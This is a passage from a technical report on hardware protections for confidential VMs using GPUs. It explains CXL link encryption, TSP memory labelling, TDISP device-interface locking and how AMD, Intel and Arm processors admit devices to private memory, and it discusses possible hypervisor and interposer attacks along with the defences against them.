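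CXL encrypts the memory addresses in cache and memory traffic, which PCIe IDE normally leaves readable. Someone with an interposer can therefore count and time flits but can't see which parts of a model the processor is reading.

CXL uses one key and one counter in each direction for cache and memory traffic together, while a PCIe stream uses three of each per direction. The counter rises by one with each MAC and forms part of the AES-GCM nonce. Because all the protocol flits in one direction share one sequence, an attacker can't move a read reply ahead of an earlier write without making the MAC check fail. This should prevent the reordering between sub-streams that affects PCIe IDE, although nobody appears to have published a test of it.

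The scheme has no equivalent of PCIe's selective streams, so the VM's owner normally has to trust every switch on the path.

### Setting up the keys

As on PCIe, the keys travel inside an SPDM session, which runs over CXL.io. The host sends each key in a CXL_KEY_PROG message, and the port stores the key as pending. Once both ends have their keys, CXL_K_SET_GO makes each transmitter send an IDE.Start flit, which marks the switch to the new keys.

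IDE doesn't encrypt or authenticate control flits such as IDE.Start, so an attacker with an interposer could insert a fake IDE.Start. If a port accepted it and restarted the counter under an old key, nonces would repeat and the encryption could fail. The CXL Consortium's *Errata for the Compute Express Link Specification Revision 3.2* (2025) lists the conditions that a port must treat as a security error, including an IDE.Start with no new key since the previous IDE.Start and a key message from a different SPDM session.

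### Sharing a MAC between flits

IDE computes one MAC for a run of consecutive protocol flits, which CXL calls a MAC epoch. The sender puts the MAC in the header slot of a later flit, no later than the sixth protocol flit after the epoch ends. In containment mode, the receiver holds the epoch's flits until it has checked the MAC. In skid mode, it releases each flit for processing immediately and, once the MAC arrives, checks it.

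| With 68-byte flits | Containment mode | Skid mode |
|---|---|---|
| Flits per MAC | 5 | 128 |
| Share of flit slots used by MACs | 5% | 0.2% |
| Data released | After the MAC check | On arrival |
| Longest wait for the MAC on a full link | About 11 nanoseconds | About 141 nanoseconds |

The last row assumes a 16-lane link at 32 gigatransfers per second, which takes about 1.06 nanoseconds to send a flit. The first flit in a containment epoch may have to wait for ten more flits, four from its own epoch and six that follow the epoch. In skid mode, the number is 133 flits.

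Containment mode uses shorter epochs with the newer 256-byte flits. According to the CXL Consortium's *Max Inband Error.Poison flits between two protocol flits* (2025), the receiver needs room for two protocol flits from the previous epoch and two from the current one. The receiver must treat a MAC as missing if it doesn't arrive within two protocol flits of the end of its epoch.

If traffic stops partway through an epoch, a receiver in containment mode could hold a finished reply indefinitely while waiting for the remaining flits. The sender can therefore end the epoch early by sending a truncated MAC, which covers only the flits sent so far, in a control flit called IDE.TMAC. It must then send a set number of idle flits before the next epoch. A protocol flit that arrives too soon causes an error and puts the link in the insecure state.

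### One altered flit in each mode

Suppose a confidential VM keeps a table in CXL memory. One bit in the table determines whether the VM may copy a buffer containing a 32-byte encryption key to memory it shares with the host. The bit is 0, which forbids the copy.

When the VM reads the table, an attacker with an interposer flips the encrypted bit in the reply and corrects the flit's ordinary checksum, which can be computed without a key. AES-GCM encrypts by combining each bit of data with a secret bit, so flipping the encrypted bit turns the 0 into a 1. IDE hides the addresses, so the attacker has to guess which flit and which bit to change, though the timing of the traffic might help.

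In containment mode, the receiver decrypts the flit but holds it until the MAC arrives. The check fails, so the receiver drops the flits and the VM never receives the 1. The VM may crash because its read was never answered, but the key stays secret.

In skid mode, the processor receives the 1 at once. A 3-gigahertz processor completes about 420 clock cycles in 141 nanoseconds, more than enough to test the bit and copy 32 bytes into shared memory. By the time the check fails, the hypervisor may already have the key.

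In both modes the port then drops all protected traffic until the link resets, and the device has to erase its secrets or block access to them. The reset also deletes the IDE keys. None of this reverses what software might already have done with the altered data, such as sending a wrong answer to a user or overwriting a good copy.

An attacker might be able to extend the 141 nanoseconds. The deadline for the MAC is counted in protocol flits rather than time, so an interposer that held back later flits could postpone the check until some other timeout ended the connection. In containment mode, this would only delay the data. This is an inference from the published rules, not a demonstrated attack.

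Makaram and Harriman leave the choice of mode to the system's designers, who must weigh skid mode's lower delay against its risks. For a confidential VM, containment mode seems the better default, since it adds at most about 11 nanoseconds on a busy link of this size. On a four-lane link, the delay would be four times as long. That would make skid mode more tempting, but skid mode would also leave altered data unchecked for longer.

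### An error warning that an attacker could delete

When a device detects corrupt data, perhaps because a memory chip has failed, it marks the data as "poisoned" so that the receiver won't use it. If the device has already sent the header, it sends the warning separately in a control flit. IDE didn't protect that flit, even in containment mode, so an attacker could delete the warning and the receiver would use the corrupt data.

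The CXL Consortium's *ECN to add late poison message protection with IDE* (2024) corrects this by including the warning in the MAC calculation for the next protocol flit. If someone deletes or changes the warning, the MAC check fails. Makaram Raghunandan, one of the four Intel employees who later reported the PCIe flaws, co-sponsored the change. The protection is optional and works only if both ends of the link support and enable it.

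### What TSP adds for memory devices

The TEE Security Protocol (TSP) deals with data after it reaches the device. *Enhancing Security in CXL* (Arora, 2025) says that TSP, alongside CMA and IDE, isolates the VM's data on a memory device. TSP first appeared in CXL 3.1, according to the CXL Consortium's *Compliance chapter additions for TSP* (2024).

After SPDM authentication, the host chooses the device's security settings and locks them before a VM uses the device's memory. The device can then report its locked configuration, including the registers that map host addresses to its memory. Without the lock, a hypervisor could change that mapping and redirect the VM's reads. The report can optionally include the link encryption settings.

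TSP labels memory as private or ordinary, and this label is called the TE state. Each request also carries a marker for the kind of memory the sender means to use. If the hypervisor sends an ordinary read for a private location, a device with read access control returns all ones instead of the data. A device with write access control drops writes whose marker doesn't match the TE state. Both controls are optional, so the host has to check that the device offers them.

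Labels can change as the VM gains or releases memory. Some devices change the label of a single 64-byte line when the host writes to it, and others require an explicit command. A device may also be able to overwrite the affected memory with zeros so the next user cannot read the VM's data.

The device can also encrypt its stored data, with a separate key for each address range. One compliance test writes a known pattern using one of these keys and reads it back. It then removes the key, writes a second pattern and checks that a read returns neither pattern.

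TSP's label only distinguishes private memory from ordinary memory, so it can't keep two confidential VMs apart by itself. The processor or separate encryption keys have to do that. TDISP, by contrast, assigns a device interface to a particular VM.

### Memory expanders and coherent accelerators

The first version of TSP covered Type 3 memory expanders connected directly to the processor, with the host managing coherence. The CXL Consortium's *Add support for HDM-DB targets with TSP* (2024) extended it to memory whose coherence the device manages, so a device can compute on private data in its own memory. The change also lets directly attached accelerators act as initiators, which send memory requests.

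When the device manages coherence, it must track which lines the processor has cached. Before it changes a line from private to ordinary, it must invalidate the processor's copy, or software could read an old private value from the cache. Devices that can't correct their records after a request with the wrong label must declare this in advance, and the host must then take extra steps, such as flushing caches in software.

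| Protection | Type 1 and 2 accelerators | Type 3 memory expanders |
|---|---|---|
| CXL.io link | PCIe IDE | PCIe IDE |
| Cache and memory link | CXL IDE | CXL IDE |
| CXL.io interface assigned to a VM | TDISP | TDISP |
| Labels for private memory | Partial, added after CXL 3.1 | TSP, since CXL 3.1 |

"Partial" reflects a disagreement between the sources about whether TSP covers accelerators. Natu (2025), in *Introducing the CXL 3.X Specification*, lists support for accelerators among TSP's main features, and Synopsys' *CXL 3.1* applies TSP to both CXL.cache and CXL.mem. But the 2024 change notice describes TSP's scope in terms of Type 3 memory expanders, and all the new message types it defines belong to CXL.mem. It doesn't explain how a host should check a GPU that caches the VM's private memory through CXL.cache, so TSP support in a GPU doesn't guarantee that the host can perform this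 check.

### A way through switches

TSP excludes devices behind switches because an ordinary CXL switch has access to the decrypted data. The CXL Consortium's *Link IDE Switch Passthrough* (2026), a change sponsored by an NVIDIA engineer, makes an exception for switches that forward the encrypted part of each cache and memory flit unchanged. With these switches, only the processor's root port and the device have the keys, as if a single link joined them.

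The exception allows only one CXL device behind the root port, though ordinary PCIe devices can share the switch. The link must use 256-byte flits, and the device can't be one that divides its memory among several hosts. The switch needs new hardware, but existing processors and devices should work without changes. The CXL Consortium warns that true end-to-end encryption for CXL may take significant time and effort.

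### Specifications and products

CXL 4.0, the latest specification, doubles the link speed to 128 gigatransfers per second and lets an accelerator combine several ports into one faster connection. One port controls IDE and TSP for the whole group. *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 4.0* (Benavides and Wagh, 2025) mentions security in its subtitle but describes no new security feature.

Products were several versions behind the specification. In November 2025, the consortium's list of tested devices contained 30 for CXL 1.1 and 30 for CXL 2.0, while CXL 3 chips were still in development. The 1.1 devices predate CXL IDE, and both groups predate TSP. A separate breakdown of 78 devices by type included 57 memory devices but only 15 of Types 1 and 2. Synopsys sells a CXL 4.0 encryption design for chipmakers to use in future products, but this doesn't show that anyone has finished a chip with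 it.

A tenant renting a GPU in late 2026 therefore shouldn't assume that CXL protects the GPU's traffic, even if the server's processor supports CXL. The GPU may connect through PCIe alone, or through NVLink, NVIDIA's own link, which these rules don't cover.

There appears to be no public security analysis of CXL's flit encryption or of TSP comparable to the Tamarin study of SPDM. Such an analysis would be worthwhile, because the gap in the protection of poison warnings shows that CXL's designers can overlook things. An obvious starting point is the rules for changing a memory label while the processor, the device and an attacker on the link are all active.

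## How TDISP locks a device interface so that it can be checked

SPDM and link encryption let a VM identify the GPU it is connected to and the firmware the GPU runs, and they keep outsiders from reading the traffic. But the hypervisor still configures the GPU, and AMD points out that checking the settings is useless if the hypervisor can change them during the check.

Under TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, the hypervisor first configures the device, which then locks its settings. The device can start work only after the VM has inspected the locked settings. If a setting that matters for security changes after the lock, the device must stop.

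### Interfaces, managers and binding

A TEE device interface (TDI) is the unit that a VM receives, which can be a whole GPU or a share of one. PCIe devices are usually shared through Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV), which gives a device one physical function and several virtual functions. The host's driver manages the device through the physical function, and the virtual functions can go to different VMs. Each virtual function is then a TDI. A VM can have several TDIs, but each TDI can belong to only one VM.

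The DSM, the trusted manager inside the device, tracks the state of each TDI separately. Its counterpart on the server is the TSM. On Intel servers, the TDX module acts as the TSM, with help from a small trusted VM that sets up the SPDM session. On AMD servers, the TSM is a separate security processor inside the chip.

Binding prepares an interface for a particular VM. In the Linux series *PCI/TSM*, the hypervisor usually does this by assigning the interface and its register ranges to the VM and having the device lock them. The VM accepts the interface in a later step, and until then it has to trust only the processor and the TSM. Once it accepts one interface, it also has to trust the device's entire DSM, which manages other tenants' interfaces too.

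### The four states

A TDI is always in one of four states, and the rules for each depend on whether a packet counts as trusted. A packet is trusted only if the T bit in its IDE prefix is set and it travels on the encrypted stream that the device recorded when it locked the interface. The stream alone isn't enough, because the hypervisor's own packets may use the same stream with the T bit clear.

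| State | Access to protected registers and memory | DMA by the interface |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | None are protected yet | Allowed as ordinary traffic |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | Device refuses all of it | Forbidden |
| RUN | Trusted packets only | Trusted packets only |
| ERROR | Device refuses all of it | Forbidden |

An interface starts in CONFIG_UNLOCKED, where the hypervisor can change anything. An ordinary VM can use it in this state, so one GPU can serve confidential and ordinary tenants at the same time. When the interface enters CONFIG_LOCKED, the device must discard requests left over from CONFIG_UNLOCKED. After that, each security-relevant setting is either read-only or triggers a move to ERROR if changed.

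These restrictions don't cover three kinds of traffic. The device can mark some register ranges as unprotected, and these stay open to the hypervisor in every state. Configuration requests also remain open. Interrupts, the signals a device sends to notify the processor, are ordinary packets unless the host asked the device to lock its interrupt table. The first version of Intel's TDX Connect doesn't support locked interrupts, so on those servers a GPU driver should treat an interrupt as a reason to check the GPU, not as proof that a job has finished.

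In the RUN state, the interface sets the T bit on all its DMA requests, even those for memory the VM shares with the host, because it can't distinguish private memory from shared memory. It ignores the T bit on the replies, since some processors clear the bit when the data comes from shared memory.

### The messages and the nonce

TDISP messages travel inside the SPDM session that also delivered the IDE keys, and the device must enforce this. If that session ends, the IDE stream becomes insecure and the interface enters the ERROR state. The commands, the encrypted traffic and the certified identity therefore all belong to the same device.

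| Request | Who asks for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GET_TDISP_VERSION, GET_TDISP_CAPABILITIES | Hypervisor | Device lists what it supports |
| LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST | Hypervisor | Moves to CONFIG_LOCKED; the reply contains a nonce |
| GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_REPORT | VM | Device describes the locked settings |
| START_INTERFACE_REQUEST | VM | Moves to RUN if the nonce is correct |
| GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_STATE | VM | Device names its current state |
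| STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST | Hypervisor, sometimes at the VM's request | Clears the VM's data and returns to CONFIG_UNLOCKED |

As with the IDE keys, the hypervisor carries these messages but only the TSM can create them. In Intel's description, a VM starts its GPU by first specifying the command to the TDX module, then requesting that the hypervisor send it. The hypervisor must get the encrypted message from the TDX module, which provides it only if the hypervisor's request matches the command the VM specified.

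The device issues a new nonce each time it locks the interface, and the start request has to return that nonce, which ties the request to one particular lock. Without this check, a start request meant for the settings the VM inspected could take effect after someone had unlocked the interface, changed its settings and locked it again. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, lists a nonce mismatch and an IDE stream that isn't secure among the conditions that produce a TDISP_ERROR reply.

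The capabilities exchange prevents an attack that exploits a mismatch in address width. Suppose a processor uses 52-bit addresses but a device handles only 48 bits. The device could not distinguish two addresses that differ only in the top four bits, so an access meant for one could reach the other. The device must therefore support addresses at least as wide as the host's, and Intel's TDX module rejects any device that reports fewer than 52 bits.

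### Reading the interface report

SPDM measurements describe the whole device, while the interface report describes the settings of one TDI. The report begins with 16 bytes of general information, followed by 16 bytes for each range of registers or memory.

| Field | What the VM learns |
|---|---|
| Firmware flag | Whether the device refuses firmware updates while the interface is locked or running |
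| DMA flags | Whether DMA requests carry a process label (PASID) |
| Translation flags | Whether the device caches address translations (ATS) and can ask the host for missing pages (PRS) |
| Interrupt and cache-hint settings | How the device sends interrupts and whether it sends caching hints |
| MMIO ranges | First page, number of pages and attributes of each range |
| Device-specific information | For an accelerator, perhaps its supported algorithms and queue depths |

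The DMA and translation flags matter because each optional feature gives the device or the host another way to affect which memory a request reaches. For example, a device that caches translations must protect that cache from untrusted changes. The first version of TDX Connect avoids the problem by requiring that DMA requests carry no process labels and that both translation features be off. Intel (2023) limits that version to external PCIe devices, assigned whole or through SR-IOV.

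The attributes of an MMIO range show whether it contains the interrupt table, whether it is unprotected, and whether that protection setting can change later. A driver must not put secrets in an unprotected range, even if it writes them with trusted packets, because the device is not required to protect them after they arrive.

According to *PCI/TSM*, the device reports addresses in pages of 4 kibibytes and adds the same offset to all of them. Because the offset is the same, the VM can still compare the sizes, order and spacing of the ranges with what the hypervisor showed it. AMD says this can reveal problems such as ranges mapped out of order, with gaps between them, or to a different device.

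The TDX module checks the DMA and translation flags but leaves the VM to check the MMIO ranges and the firmware flag. *coco*, a set of proposed Linux patches for Arm's confidential VMs, adds guest code that validates the MMIO ranges in the report.

### Assigning one virtual GPU

Suppose a tenant rents one virtual function of a shared GPU on an Intel server. The function has 16 mebibytes of command registers (4,096 pages), a 16-gibibyte window onto its share of GPU memory (4,194,304 pages) and a small unprotected range for interrupts. The SPDM session and the encrypted stream already exist.

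1. The hypervisor creates the virtual function and chooses addresses for its three ranges. The function is in CONFIG_UNLOCKED.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module for a lock request. The request names the encrypted stream and can forbid firmware updates. The GPU locks the function and replies with a nonce.
3. The VM starts, finds the function in its list of PCIe devices and gets the GPU's certificates and measurements from the hypervisor.
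4. The VM hashes those documents and asks the TDX module whether the hash matches the one recorded when the SPDM session began. This exposes a hypervisor that swapped in another GPU's documents. The VM then judges the documents by its own policy.
5. The VM asks the TDX module whether the session is with that same GPU and whether the module itself set every key for the stream.
6. The VM requests the interface report, which has 64 bytes before its device-specific part. It checks the three ranges and the firmware flag.
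7. The VM accepts the register and DMA mappings, which the processor then enforces.
8. The VM asks for the start request. The GPU checks the nonce and enters RUN.

The driver can now give the GPU the address of the weights in private memory, and the GPU fetches them directly. The VM no longer needs a bounce buffer or software encryption.

The measurements in step 3 may predate the VM, because the host collects them when it first connects the GPU. A VM that needs newer measurements can have the TSM collect them again.

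### A hypervisor that moves an address range

After the VM has read the report, the hypervisor could try three ways of moving the 16-gibibyte window so that the weights go somewhere else.

The host could write a new address into the GPU's base address register. The GPU must detect the change and move the function to the ERROR state. The start request then fails before the VM has sent any weights.

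The hypervisor is instead allowed to stop the function, move the window and lock the function again. The GPU then issues a new nonce, so a start request with the old one fails. But the TSM also has the new nonce, because the hypervisor had to ask it for the stop and lock messages. The TSM must therefore void the VM's earlier approval and require the VM to inspect the function again. The nonce lets the TSM identify each lock, but a badly designed TSM could still fail to use it properly.

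The third way is to change the processor's page tables so that the VM's address leads to another device. This changes nothing on the GPU, so the GPU stays locked, its report is still accurate, and only the processor's own memory checks can catch the change.

### A hypervisor that resets the GPU during use

Resets are dangerous because they can return settings to their defaults while a VM's data is still in the device. The effect depends on what the hypervisor resets:

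| What is reset | This VM's interface | Other interfaces | Encrypted stream | SPDM session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One virtual function | ERROR | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| The physical function that contains the IDE registers | ERROR | ERROR | Insecure | Unaffected |
| The whole GPU | CONFIG_UNLOCKED or ERROR | Same | Insecure | Ends |

Intel's device guide is inconsistent about which state interfaces enter after a full reset. Its text puts every interface in CONFIG_UNLOCKED, but its summary table puts them in ERROR. Either way, the interface leaves RUN, and the device must clear the VM's data and all its keys.

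Suppose the hypervisor resets only the tenant's virtual function while the GPU is processing a prompt. The GPU moves the function to ERROR, stops its DMA and refuses further access to its protected memory. The GPU must also reject any data the function requested earlier that arrives after this point. The hypervisor can't put the function back into RUN without a new lock and a new start request.

The VM can't rely on a warning from the GPU. Its reads usually return all ones, and Intel advises designing registers so that all ones is never a valid value. That isn't possible for every kind of data. All ones means "not a number" in 16-bit floating-point formats, but as a signed 8-bit integer it means −1, which could be a genuine result. Results that the GPU writes by DMA stop arriving, so the buffer keeps its old contents. A careful driver checks the interface's state before relying on a suspicious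 result.

Other events that lead to ERROR include a change to the interface's ID on the bus and corrupted data that the device can't recover.

### Ending an assignment

Either the VM or the hypervisor can end an assignment. The VM may ask for the interface to be stopped because it has finished using it or because new measurements show unacceptable firmware, and it can check the interface's state afterwards. The hypervisor can stop the interface at any time without the VM's agreement. The device must erase the VM's private data before returning the interface to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. It may also return the interface from ERROR to CONFIG_UNLOCKED without a stop request, but only after erasing that data.

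AMD designed its version to release the host's resources even if the device has stopped responding or is no longer in the server. In those cases the tenant gets no confirmation that the device erased anything.

Packets still in transit are another problem. A late reply could match the next tenant's read if both reads use the same tag, much as in CVE-2025-9613. Intel gives device makers three options: never reuse the tag of an unanswered read, stay in the ERROR state until the reply arrives or times out, or reset the device. CVE-2025-9614 arises because clearing the device's memory doesn't remove delayed writes that are still outside the device.

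### Firmware updates during use

Cloud operators want to fix GPU firmware without evicting tenants, but an update can replace the code that the VM checked. The lock request can forbid updates, and the SPDM session's policy determines whether the session may continue after one.

If the lock request forbids firmware updates, the operator has to stop the interface before installing one. If both settings allow updates, the device may switch to new firmware while the session, the encrypted stream and the interface stay active. The VM can then collect new measurements, but the new firmware may have handled the VM's data before the VM checks them.

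The device must verify the integrity of each update and refuse older versions, so a hypervisor shouldn't be able to install its own code or restore a known flaw. A tenant who trusts the manufacturer's future releases may accept that, but one who wants to approve each release should require the firmware flag in the interface report to be set.

### Traffic between two devices

A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which then exchange intermediate results. In the simpler of the two ways to do this over PCIe, the first GPU sends its data to the processor's root complex, which decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the second GPU. The ordinary TDISP rules apply on each side.

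The GPUs can instead communicate over a direct encrypted stream. An optional message, BIND_P2P_STREAM_REQUEST, configures an interface to accept this stream as well as its usual one. The direct route avoids the processor, but it requires the device to cache address translations, so it relies more heavily on the device to use only permitted addresses. The first version of TDX Connect supports only the route through the root complex.

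### Devices on the same chip as the processor

Some accelerators are built into the same chip as the processor and have no PCIe link. *SoC peripheral TDISP* (Hartley, 2024), a Qualcomm presentation, proposes using TDISP's locking scheme for these as well. Encryption and SPDM become optional under this proposal because the connections are fixed when the chip is made and isolated inside it, so nobody can insert an interposer or swap the device for an impostor.

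The hypervisor configures an on-chip accelerator too, so the VM still needs the lock and the report. On-chip devices also have features that the PCIe rules don't cover, such as extra DMA connections, interrupts sent over dedicated wires, and dependencies shared with other parts of the chip. Hartley asked Linux developers to make their TDISP code general enough to handle them.

### What the VM has to take on trust

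The SPDM session prevents the hypervisor from forging TDISP commands, and the processor can block the device's access to private memory until the VM approves it. Unlike these protections, the lock depends on the device working correctly after the handshake. A VM can't see inside a GPU to confirm that a register is frozen, so it relies on the DSM to detect changes and report them accurately.

TDISP also gives device makers a list of duties that its messages can't verify:

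- The device must keep each interface's data separate from other interfaces and from functions that aren't part of TDISP.
- The physical function must not be able to weaken the protection of its virtual functions, even though its job is to manage them.
- The lock must cover the device's own registers for memory mapping, caching and DMA, as well as the standard PCIe ones.
- Memory on the device must keep the VM's data confidential. Protecting that memory against tampering is optional.
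- Debugging features must not expose the VM's data.

Isolation between tenants is the most important of these for a shared GPU. Suppose a bug in the GPU's memory manager lets one virtual function read another's memory. Both interfaces would still lock correctly, return accurate reports and reject untrusted packets while one tenant copied the other's model weights. The measurements would still match the manufacturer's reference values, because the bug is in the genuine firmware or hardware.

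Solomon notes that TDISP specifies the DSM's functions well, but advises chip designers to look very closely at the hardware and software they use to build the DSM. A tenant who can't examine the implementation can reduce the risk by renting a whole GPU that no other tenant is using. The device must still erase the previous tenant's data properly.

### Compliance tests and the missing proof

Intel's published *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility* tests whether a device's SPDM, IDE and TDISP features work with Intel's root ports and TDX module. It refers to SPDM 1.2.2 and PCIe versions up to 6.2, so it predates SPDM's quantum-resistant algorithms. DMTF's open-source SPDM emulator also includes sample TDISP code for both the host and the device, which developers can use to test a device before they have a suitable server.

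Intel's program is meant to test interoperability, but a device can follow every message format and still fail to isolate its tenants. A useful isolation test would write a known pattern through one virtual function, stop that function, assign the same memory to another VM and search for the pattern. This would catch only the kinds of leaks the test's designers had thought of. It would resemble the CXL Consortium's key-removal test for TSP.

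Nobody appears to have published a formal analysis of TDISP. The Tamarin proofs by Cremers and colleagues don't cover it because they leave out vendor-defined SPDM requests, which carry TDISP's messages.

TDISP seems well suited to such an analysis because it has only four states and a handful of required messages. The difficulty is in what can happen between messages, such as resets, lost sessions, firmware updates and delayed packets. Researchers could use a TDISP model to look for mistakes like the pre-shared-key flaw in SPDM, for example a start request that takes effect after the approved settings have changed.

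## How the processor admits a device to private memory

TDISP can lock a GPU and report its settings to a confidential VM, but it doesn't give the GPU access to the VM's private memory. The processor controls access to that memory and normally blocks every device. After checking a device interface, the VM can accept it, which means deciding to let that one interface access private memory. The VM sends its decision to the processor's security manager, the TSM, which changes the access tables. The hardware then enforces the decision on every transfer.

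Without acceptance, TDISP would fail in one of two ways. If the processor kept every device out, the IOMMU would block even correctly marked and encrypted requests for the weights from a GPU in the RUN state, and the VM would have to go back to bounce buffers. If the processor instead admitted any device in the RUN state, the hypervisor could choose the device, including a card of its own design that follows TDISP perfectly, has a certificate from an unknown maker, and copies the VM's memory. Only the VM's owner knows which makers and firmware versions to trust.

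The processor also has to protect traffic in both directions. It must limit a device's DMA to the memory of the VM that accepted it, and it must ensure that the VM's MMIO reads and writes reach that device. The GPU can't check the second condition itself.

### AMD SEV-TIO

AMD's design builds on the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which SEV-SNP already uses. The RMP records the owner of each page of server memory. The CPU checks it when software accesses a page, and the IOMMU checks it when a device does.

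SEV-TIO lets the IOMMU treat an accepted interface as part of the VM instead of as host software. AMD's TSM, the Secure Processor, maintains a Secure Device Table that the hypervisor can't write. Each entry records which VM owns an interface and the interface's privilege level inside that VM. SEV-SNP lets a VM divide its software into several privilege levels, so the VM can block a GPU from accessing memory reserved for the VM's most sensitive code.

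Suppose VM A has accepted a GPU function, which now reads a batch of weights:

1. The request arrives with the function's requester ID, the number that identifies it on PCIe.
2. The IOMMU looks up that ID in the Secure Device Table and finds VM A.
3. The IOMMU translates the address. VM A's own tables may handle the first part of the translation, and the hypervisor's tables handle the rest.
4. The IOMMU looks up the resulting page in the RMP and applies the checks it would apply to VM A's own software.
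5. If VM A owns the page, the read goes ahead. Otherwise the IOMMU blocks it.

The hypervisor still writes some of the tables in step 3, so it can point the address at VM B's memory. But the RMP lists VM B as that page's owner, so step 4 fails. The RMP also records each page's address inside its VM, so the hypervisor can't swap two of VM A's own pages either.

For MMIO, SEV-TIO maps the GPU's registers into the VM as private pages. Each page's RMP entry has a Validated bit, which the VM sets when it starts using the page. If the hypervisor changes the entry, the bit clears, and the hypervisor can't set it again. The VM's next access to the page then causes an exception instead of sending data to the wrong device.

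A VM normally sets this bit with a processor instruction, but the instruction doesn't work for MMIO pages. AMD therefore added a request for the Secure Processor to set the bit. Before making the request, the VM has to compare the hypervisor's mappings with the TDISP interface report. If the VM validates a page that leads to the wrong device, the bit will protect the wrong mapping.

The IOMMU also keeps recent translations in a cache. If the VM gives up a page, an old translation could let the GPU keep using it. Ordinarily the hypervisor passes the VM's commands to the IOMMU, so a hostile hypervisor could report that it had cleared the cache when it hadn't. SEV-TIO requires the VM to use a virtual IOMMU (vIOMMU), a hardware interface that takes commands directly from the VM. The VM reaches the vIOMMU through MMIO, and the hypervisor could offer the VM a fake vIOMMU. AMD therefore has a binding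 procedure for the vIOMMU, similar to the one for devices.

### Intel TDX Connect

Intel's TSM is the TDX module, which runs on the main processor cores in a protected mode. The hypervisor first turns on TDX Connect for an I/O hub, a part of the processor that has its own PCIe ports and IOMMU. From then on, only the module can write certain IOMMU registers. Before turning TDX Connect off, the hypervisor must unbind every interface and disconnect every TDISP device.

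Intel has changed which component runs SPDM. An earlier Intel specification gave the job to the TEE-IO provisioning agent (TPA), a small trusted VM. According to a set of personal notes, *Intel TDX Trusted I/O (TDISP)*, the agent collected the device's certificates and measurements and set up the session. The June 2025 architecture has no such agent, and the TDX module writes the SPDM requests and checks the replies itself.

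The TDX module's original design didn't suit SPDM handshakes, which involve many slow exchanges, because each call to the module occupied a processor core until it finished. Linux developer Dan Williams explained in a June 2026 message on the kernel mailing list that Intel's new TDX Module Extensions let the processor interrupt a long call and resume it later. The extensions take about 50 megabytes of memory, which the host can never reclaim.

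The evidence the module collects for the VM includes the device's signature over the complete exchange of measurement messages. Intel chose this over a bare list of measurements because a device may run its SPDM session in less trusted firmware, which could fabricate a list. That firmware couldn't forge the signature, because only the device's root of trust holds the signing key.

The module then sets up the encrypted stream over the SPDM session, as described earlier. To control DMA on that stream, Intel gave the IOMMU a second set of translation tables:

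| | Ordinary tables | Trusted tables |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls them | Hypervisor | TDX module |
| Which requests use them | T bit clear | T bit set |
| What they lead to | Shared memory | The VM's protected page tables |

The trusted tables lead to the same protected page tables that the CPU uses for the VM's private memory. The GPU and the VM's software therefore reach the same page at the same address, and the hypervisor can't remap a page for one without remapping it for the other. AMD leaves part of the translation to the hypervisor and checks the result, whereas Intel doesn't use the hypervisor's tables for private DMA.

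The hypervisor can ask the module to connect a GPU to a VM's memory, but the mapping stays inactive, or "pending", until the VM accepts it. MMIO pages also start as pending. The module keeps a table of which interface owns each MMIO page. When the VM accepts a page, the module checks that the hypervisor mapped the page correctly and assigned it to the VM that owns the interface.

A VM on an Intel server doesn't normally send commands to the IOMMU directly. The hypervisor asks the module to clear old translations, and the module releases a private page back to the hypervisor only after the relevant IOMMUs have finished clearing them.

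The design also limits what the operator can do with a VM's memory. While an interface is attached, the hypervisor can't block any of the VM's private pages, so it can't swap them to disk or move them to make room for other VMs. The VM can choose to release a page. An operator can update the TDX module with devices attached. The VMs have to pause during the update, but the devices may keep reading and writing private memory.

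Some of these details may change. Intel still lists the June 2025 architecture as its latest, but in September 2026 it published a draft programming interface for a "simplified" TDX Connect architecture. Intel's *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface 2.0 extension*, a February 2026 draft, is marked as a work in progress with no product commitment. The June 2025 document contains a leftover editor's note about whether attestation is the tenant's responsibility or the hypervisor's. Elsewhere it requires the VM to check the device independently, and a tenant who doesn't trust the hypervisor couldn't rely on its approval.

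### Arm and RISC-V

In Arm's CCA, the TSM is the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), which runs on the main cores in a protected mode. The host collects a device's evidence and passes it to the VM, which checks the evidence against hashes from the RMM. The VM then checks the MMIO ranges and enables DMA only after attestation succeeds, according to K.V (2026), in *[RFC PATCH v4 00/11] coco/TSM*. Those Linux patches follow a beta version of the RMM 2.0 specification and were still a request for comments in April 2026.

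RISC-V's confidential VM technology is called CoVE, and CoVE-IO extends it to devices. Linux developers designed their shared code to support CoVE-IO as well as the equivalents from AMD, Intel and Arm, but only those three appear to have had implementations under development in December 2025.

### How much more code a tenant has to trust

A tenant who uses confidential VMs already trusts the processor maker's security manager. Device support adds several tasks to that manager, including reading SPDM messages from devices that nobody has authenticated yet. The libspdm flaw CVE-2023-32690 was in this kind of code.

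| Design | Where the manager runs | Main additions for devices |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-TIO | Separate processor on the chip | SPDM, IDE keys, TDISP, Secure Device Table, MMIO validation |
| Intel TDX Connect | Main cores, protected mode | SPDM, IDE keys, TDISP, trusted DMA tables, MMIO ownership table |
| Arm CCA | Main cores, protected mode | TDISP state changes, hashes of device evidence |

The Arm row covers only the functions in the Linux patches, so its shorter list doesn't show that Arm's design is simpler.

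Intel's earlier design had one more trusted component than the newer one, but it kept SPDM in a separate VM. A bug in the code that reads device messages might have compromised only that VM and the devices it handled. In the newer design, the same bug could endanger the component that protects every confidential VM on the server, depending on how well Intel isolates the extensions. Neither Intel nor AMD appears to have published a count of the trusted code that device support adds, since the 50-megabyte figure measures memory.

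Each maker also writes its own manager. *TDISP enablement*, a message on a kernel mailing list, points out that this code isn't part of Linux and isn't shared between makers. Reviewing one manager therefore reveals little about the others. Intel publishes the TDX module's source code, so outsiders can at least examine it.

Linux code counts as trusted only if it runs inside the VM. Linux 6.19 added about 4,300 lines of device-security code, mostly for the host. A bug in the host code might keep a VM from getting its GPU but shouldn't expose private memory. AMD's proposed code for the VM's kernel adds about 1,100 lines, which the tenant has to trust along with the GPU driver.

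### What Linux supports

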